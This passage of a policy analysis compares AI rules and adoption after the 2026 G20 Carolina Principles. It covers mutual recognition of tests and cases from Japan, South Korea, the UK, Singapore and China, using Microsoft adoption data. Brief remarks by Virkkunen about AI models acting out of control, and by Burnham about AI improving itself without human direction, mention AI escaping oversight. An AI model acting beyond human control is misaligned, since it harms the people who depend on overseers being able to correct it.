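On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina adopted principles the United States had proposed for emerging technologies. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all G20 nations had endorsed them, and according to press reports, these included China and Russia (The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026).

G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) probably covers every member except South Africa. It names no countries and describes the signatories only as the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". The United States had refused South Africa accreditation for G20 finance meetings in April, which in effect shut it out for the rest of the year, according to Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026). Poland had attended the first meeting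 of the American presidency as a guest, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *S’Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*.

Accounts of the principles' content also differ. Before the meeting, a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The Star reported afterwards that the principles include this request, but the adopted text has no such clause. Its principles for governments include applying existing sector rules "where appropriate", limiting new rules to gaps in existing law, using sandboxes, and considering "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", which few governments have tried to estimate.

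The principles are not binding. Each list begins with "We aim to", and the preamble preserves national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that adopting them does not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). The EU could therefore sign without changing the AI Act, which it can argue fills gaps in older law. After the meeting, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, welcomed innovation but wanted governments to prepare together for new threats, including attacks by AI models acting out of control. G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Florida this December.

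### Common standards and mutual recognition

A supplier saves more if two countries accept the same test than if they share the same principles. Suppose the lenient country in the first example introduces its own test of hiring tools, which costs €80,000 a year and checks mostly the same things as the strict country's test. With a common technical standard, the supplier tests once and uses the result in both countries. The two laws can still differ on what must be disclosed and to whom.

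Mutual recognition works even when the standards differ. Each country keeps its own requirements but accepts certificates from the other's testing bodies, so a manufacturer can have its product checked at home against the other country's rules. Article 39 of the AI Act allows this for countries that have an agreement with the EU.

The G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) went less far. In it, ministers recognised that AI could help to compare standards and reduce duplicate testing, but they did not promise to accept each other's test results. Common standards also take years to write, as the EU's delay has shown, and a country that wants stricter protection may not trust a foreign test.

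Even a full agreement would help some suppliers far more than others. A maker of AI for medical devices often needs an outside body to examine its product, so recognition could spare it a second examination. Most providers of hiring tools assess themselves under the AI Act, so they will have no outside certificate for another country to recognise. They would gain more from a common standard for what to test.

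## National cases from Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore and China

Mutual recognition would leave each country free to choose its own AI rules, and their choices so far differ widely. Most of Singapore's rules are voluntary, while China requires companies to register a chatbot before offering it to the public. If strict rules greatly slow adoption, people and firms in strict countries should use AI less. Checking this requires a measure of AI use that covers all the countries.

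### One measure for five countries

The most quoted international ranking comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) bases its estimates on anonymised data on the use of the company's software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in early 2026 with 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st with 31.3%.

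| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| United Kingdom | 36.4% | 38.9% | 42.2% | |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | |

The last column comes from press reports on Microsoft's next edition. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) is the source for South Korea, and *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (凤凰网, 2026) is the source for Singapore and Japan.

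The ranking conflicts with other surveys. It puts France, at 47.8%, far above the United States, but Bick and colleagues found that American workers use generative AI more than French workers, both at work and outside it. It also puts Denmark (31.2%) level with Poland (31.0%), although Eurostat found that Danish firms were five times as likely as Polish firms to use AI in 2025. AI use can differ between people and firms, but one would expect such a large gap between firms to show up at least partly in individual use.

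Changes within one country are probably more reliable than comparisons between countries, because errors in the adjustments should stay similar from one period to the next. But the measure counts anyone who has used a chatbot even once, and it does not cover most of the hiring tools and diagnostic systems that strict AI rules mainly address.

### Japan's law to promote AI

Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI in May 2025. The law requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI policy but sets no fines. If someone's use of AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give advice. Older laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

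Japan's government chose to promote AI because too few people used it. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed the policy in the journal *Risk Sciences*. In *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a summary of the article by its publisher, KeAi, Yokoyama describes the problem as "the economic and social cost of AI going unused". Japan lacks workers in farming, nursing, construction and other sectors, and many of the engineers who maintain its ageing computer systems will soon retire.

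Japanese reluctance to adopt AI seems to be mainly about trust. In Wang and Yokoyama's cross-country surveys, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. This might be a reason for more rules if rules reassure people, but the experiments with labels and certificates give only mixed evidence that they do.

Voluntary guidelines also influence companies in Japan more than the text of the law suggests. Ministries have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, and companies that care about their reputation tend to follow them. A country without this tradition could copy the law and get much weaker safeguards, or lower costs for its firms.

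Personal use of generative AI in Japan has risen sharply since the law passed, and the share of firms trying it out has approached international levels, according to KeAi. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in Japan rose by almost half between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its estimate for the world rose by about a quarter.

The law may have contributed, but AI models also became much better at Japanese. On a test of general knowledge, the gap between their English and Japanese scores shrank from 20 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 9 for GPT-4o. Microsoft reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. The law took full effect in September 2025, so the national figures cannot separate its effect from that of the better models.

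Wang and Yokoyama find that the strategy has limited effect when firms have to reorganise. The gap between large and small firms in actual AI deployment has not narrowed. Wang argues that promotion makes AI cheaper to try, but does not give small firms the money, technical staff or managerial authority to replace their systems and redesign their work. The government seems to agree, since its second AI plan, adopted in July 2026, aims to change how organisations work and make decisions.

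Small Japanese firms have almost no compliance costs from AI law, yet they still lag behind large firms in adopting AI. Some of the gap between small and large firms in Europe would therefore probably exist without the AI Act. But the Japanese case cannot show how much strict rules for small firms would widen the gap there.

Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance is weak protection against rare disasters, and that a law designed to promote AI could make it harder to introduce binding rules later. Adoption figures don't measure either risk.

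### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Of the laws in these five countries, it most resembles the EU's AI Act. Its strictest duties cover "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. Companies that offer such systems must manage the risks, provide human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. Companies must also tell users in advance when a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label generative AI output. They have extra safety duties for the largest models.

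South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly €18,000, whereas a breach of the EU's high-risk duties will carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large supplier, damage to its reputation or an official order to correct a product may matter more than the fine.

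The South Korean government presents its AI law as a way to both build trust and strengthen the industry. The law also provides for public support for AI companies, data centres and adoption by small firms. The 2026 budget set aside about 10 trillion won for AI, though much of that is for computing power and developing Korean models.

Japan is an obvious comparison for South Korea because the two are neighbours and AI models were long weak in both languages. From the second half of 2025, before the Korean law took effect, to the second quarter of 2026, after it did, AI use rose by 9.9 percentage points in South Korea and by 5.6 in Japan. A difference-in-differences estimate would suggest that the law raised use by 4.3 points, but only if use would otherwise have risen equally in both countries.

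South Korea and Japan were not on parallel trends before the law took effect, so the difference in their growth afterwards doesn't measure the law's effect. Between the first and second halves of 2025, before the law, AI use rose by 4.8 percentage points in South Korea and 2.4 in Japan. In relative terms, Korean use grew faster than Japanese use by about 4 percentage points before the law and 3 after it. These figures show no sign of an effect in either direction.

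The Korean rise has another likely explanation. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025*, South Korea climbed seven places in the ranking in the second half of 2025. Microsoft links this to GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models and led to a surge in ChatGPT use.

The Korean case therefore shows that a general AI law can take effect without visibly slowing the spread of chatbots. But the law requires little more of a chatbot than a notice and a label, which are unlikely to deter many users. A better test would compare the use of AI for hiring, lending and diagnosis before and after January 2026, and again once the authorities begin to impose fines.

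### The United Kingdom without a general AI law

British firms that use AI must follow data protection, equality and consumer law and the rules of their sector, but the UK has no general AI law. Successive governments have given different reasons for not passing one. Pinsent Masons' *AI laws inevitable but not right for today, says UK government* reports the government's earlier view that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but that it made sense to wait until people understood the risks better.

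A later UK government put more weight on growth. It endorsed all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for it. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach*, one recommendation was to move towards more centralised regulation if sector regulators did too little to promote innovation.

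The Office for National Statistics found that among UK firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. The rates in Denmark and Finland, where parts of the AI Act already apply, were higher in 2026, although the surveys are not fully comparable.

British firms that use AI also make limited use of it. Their average number of AI technologies rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 over the same period, and only 10% say they use AI extensively.

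The *UK business data survey 2026* gives a higher rate, 41%, but only for businesses that handle digitised data. These make up 86% of all businesses, so if the others use no AI, the overall rate is again about 35%.

Few British firms cite regulation as an obstacle to adopting AI. In June 2026, 41% of firms with at least ten employees reported no obstacles, according to the Office for National Statistics. A lack of expertise had delayed adoption at about 18% of firms with 100 to 249 employees, and cost had delayed it at 7% to 14% of firms, depending on their size. Firms reported regulatory issues less often.

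That doesn't mean they worry less about the law than EU firms do, since only about 6% of all EU firms cited unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using AI.

### The British dispute over frontier models

The British debate in late 2026 was mainly about frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and their developers. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under the compact, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks.

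Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated these international principles should come before a British AI bill, for which the government has no timetable. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government had struggled to agree on how far rules should go.

Two parliamentary committees want legislation sooner. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law with duties proportionate to risk. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It listed ten gaps in British safeguards. For example, developers have no general duty to report incidents, and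 the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has no legal right to examine a model before release.

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected this approach on 6 December. He told the BBC that the danger of such a law would be if Britain "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed compulsory independent testing before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, a Press Association report (Corbett, 2026), reports Reynolds as saying that reducing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

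Reynolds and like-minded officials worry about whether British people and firms can use the newest models, which matters for adoption, and whether the AI Security Institute can test those models early. Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American tools.

For users, the evidence on product launches gives Reynolds limited support. Few models in the GovAI count came late to the UK, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release in the EU. But the EU is a much larger market than the UK, so developers have more reason to accept its conditions.

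A developer's response to a British law would probably depend on how much work the law adds. If the required test were close to the institute's existing voluntary tests, the developer would lose sales by leaving the British market and save little. If a British regulator could delay a launch for months, the developer might release the model elsewhere first. British firms would then have to wait for the model, but they would still get it.

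The institute's early access to models is more fragile, with or without an AI law. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites reports in October that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Britain had no AI law when the White House made the original decision, so avoiding legislation did not protect its access. The episode still supports Reynolds's point that Britain depends on decisions made abroad.

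AI use in Britain, as in the United States, has grown quickly without a general AI law to reassure people, which weakens the committee's claim about trust. Most of the ten gaps concern the developers of advanced models, so a law that filled them would change little about how a British employer may use a hiring tool.

### Singapore's voluntary rules and public money

Singapore has no general AI law either. Its government publishes frameworks for governing AI responsibly, with separate versions for generative AI and AI agents, and offers a free testing toolkit called AI Verify. Both are voluntary. Binding rules include the data protection law and a ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections. The government argues that it can update guidance faster than legislation, and that a small country has to stay attractive to international companies.

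Singapore came second in Microsoft's ranking, with 64.3% in the second quarter of 2026. People often cite it as proof that light-touch regulation works, but its government also spends heavily to promote AI adoption. The Productivity Solutions Grant pays small and medium-sized firms up to half the price of approved software, and the state subsidises AI training.

Such support can easily outweigh the cost of rules. In a hypothetical example, a tool costs S$10,000, a grant pays half, and a strict law adds S$4,000 in compliance costs. The firm would pay S$9,000, which is less than an unsubsidised firm would pay in a country with no rules. Because Singapore has both lenient rules and large subsidies, we cannot tell from its high adoption rate which of them matters more.

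Singapore is also rich. Its output per person was US$90,700 in 2025, second only to Switzerland's US$100,000 (Ngo, 2026, *Which Southeast Asian country ranks second globally in AI adoption*). But Switzerland, which has no general AI law either, had an AI adoption rate of only 37.8% in early 2026, so neither wealth nor the absence of such a law is enough to explain Singapore's rate. Singapore's population is also entirely urban, and its main language of business is English, the language in which AI models work best.

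Many people in Singapore seem to use AI before their employers have a clear strategy for it. In a Microsoft survey reported in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), 78% of AI users there saw an urgent need to adapt to AI, but only 24% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on a strategy, slightly below the global average of 26%. Firms may therefore have changed less than the ranking suggests.

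### China's rules on content and its targets for use

China has binding rules on AI but no single general law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have been responsible for its output, and that output must respect "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register the service. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The authorities can order a company to suspend its service. The government says it aims to combine development with security.

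China's government also sets targets for adoption. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, AI agents, smart devices and similar applications are to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local governments and state-owned companies have a strong incentive to report progress towards these targets, so their figures need independent checks.

Estimates of generative AI use in China differ by more than a factor of two. Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age adults used it in the first half of 2025, while the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. Microsoft's rate was 16.4% in early 2026, almost unchanged from the previous period, but the estimate is less certain because Microsoft's data cover parts of China poorly, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who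 use generative AI* (2026).

If China's official count is roughly right, strict rules on chatbots and fast uptake can coexist. The rules delayed products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the whole public only on 31 August, after the authorities approved it. Hundreds of other services have since registered. The rules mainly burden providers, and people can use a chatbot without any paperwork once it is on the market.

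China is a much weaker example of strict regulation when firms use AI internally. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A steelmaker can use AI to find flaws in its products, and a bank's staff can use an internal assistant to summarise documents, without either company having to register anything. High adoption in Chinese factories would therefore not show that factories can cope with strict rules, because the rules on content do not cover this kind of industrial use.

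China's privacy law, in force since 2021, requires automated decisions about individuals to be fair and lets people refuse decisions that have a major effect on them if no human was involved. These duties are closer to the European ones, so Chinese hiring and lending would be better places to study the effect of strict rules than chatbots or factories. Neither Microsoft nor the official count measures AI use in hiring or lending.

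### Strictness and adoption side by side

The table ranks the countries roughly from most lenient to strictest, based only on their AI rules. Including privacy law would change the UK's position, because its privacy law is stricter than Singapore's.

| | Main rules on AI | Sanctions | People using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks | Only under narrow or older laws | 63.4% |
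| Japan | Promotion law, guidelines | None in the promotion law | 22.5% |
| United Kingdom | No general AI law; existing regulators | Under older laws | 42.2% |
| South Korea | General law with duties for high-impact AI | Fines up to 30 million won, suspended until at least January 2027 | 37.1% |
| China | Registration, content and labelling rules | Suspension of service, fines under other laws | 16.4% |

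Among the four countries other than Japan, those with stricter rules have lower adoption. But five countries are too few to rule out chance. If the five adoption rates were assigned to the countries at random, the rank correlation between strictness and adoption would be at least this negative about 12% of the time (14 of 120 possible assignments).

The pattern also depends on a doubtful figure for China. Comparing the official Chinese count with Microsoft's rates for the same half of 2025 would put China level with the UK instead of last, and the pattern would almost disappear.

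Adoption can also influence the rules. Japan chose a law to promote AI because few people there used AI. If other countries with low adoption do the same, lenient laws will be associated with low use even if they increase it. A country where AI spreads quickly may also see more harm and regulate sooner, which would make strict rules look better for adoption than they are.

Even a reliable pattern would not show what caused it. Suppose AI use depends on a common starting level plus the effects of rules, income, skills and subsidies. That makes five unknowns, and five countries provide only five rates to estimate them from. Unless two of these factors move together exactly, some set of values will fit the rates perfectly, whether or not rules have any real effect. Adding language, which seems to have mattered in Japan and South Korea, makes six unknowns. Many sets of values would then fit equally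 well, including some in which strict rules reduce adoption and others in which they increase it.
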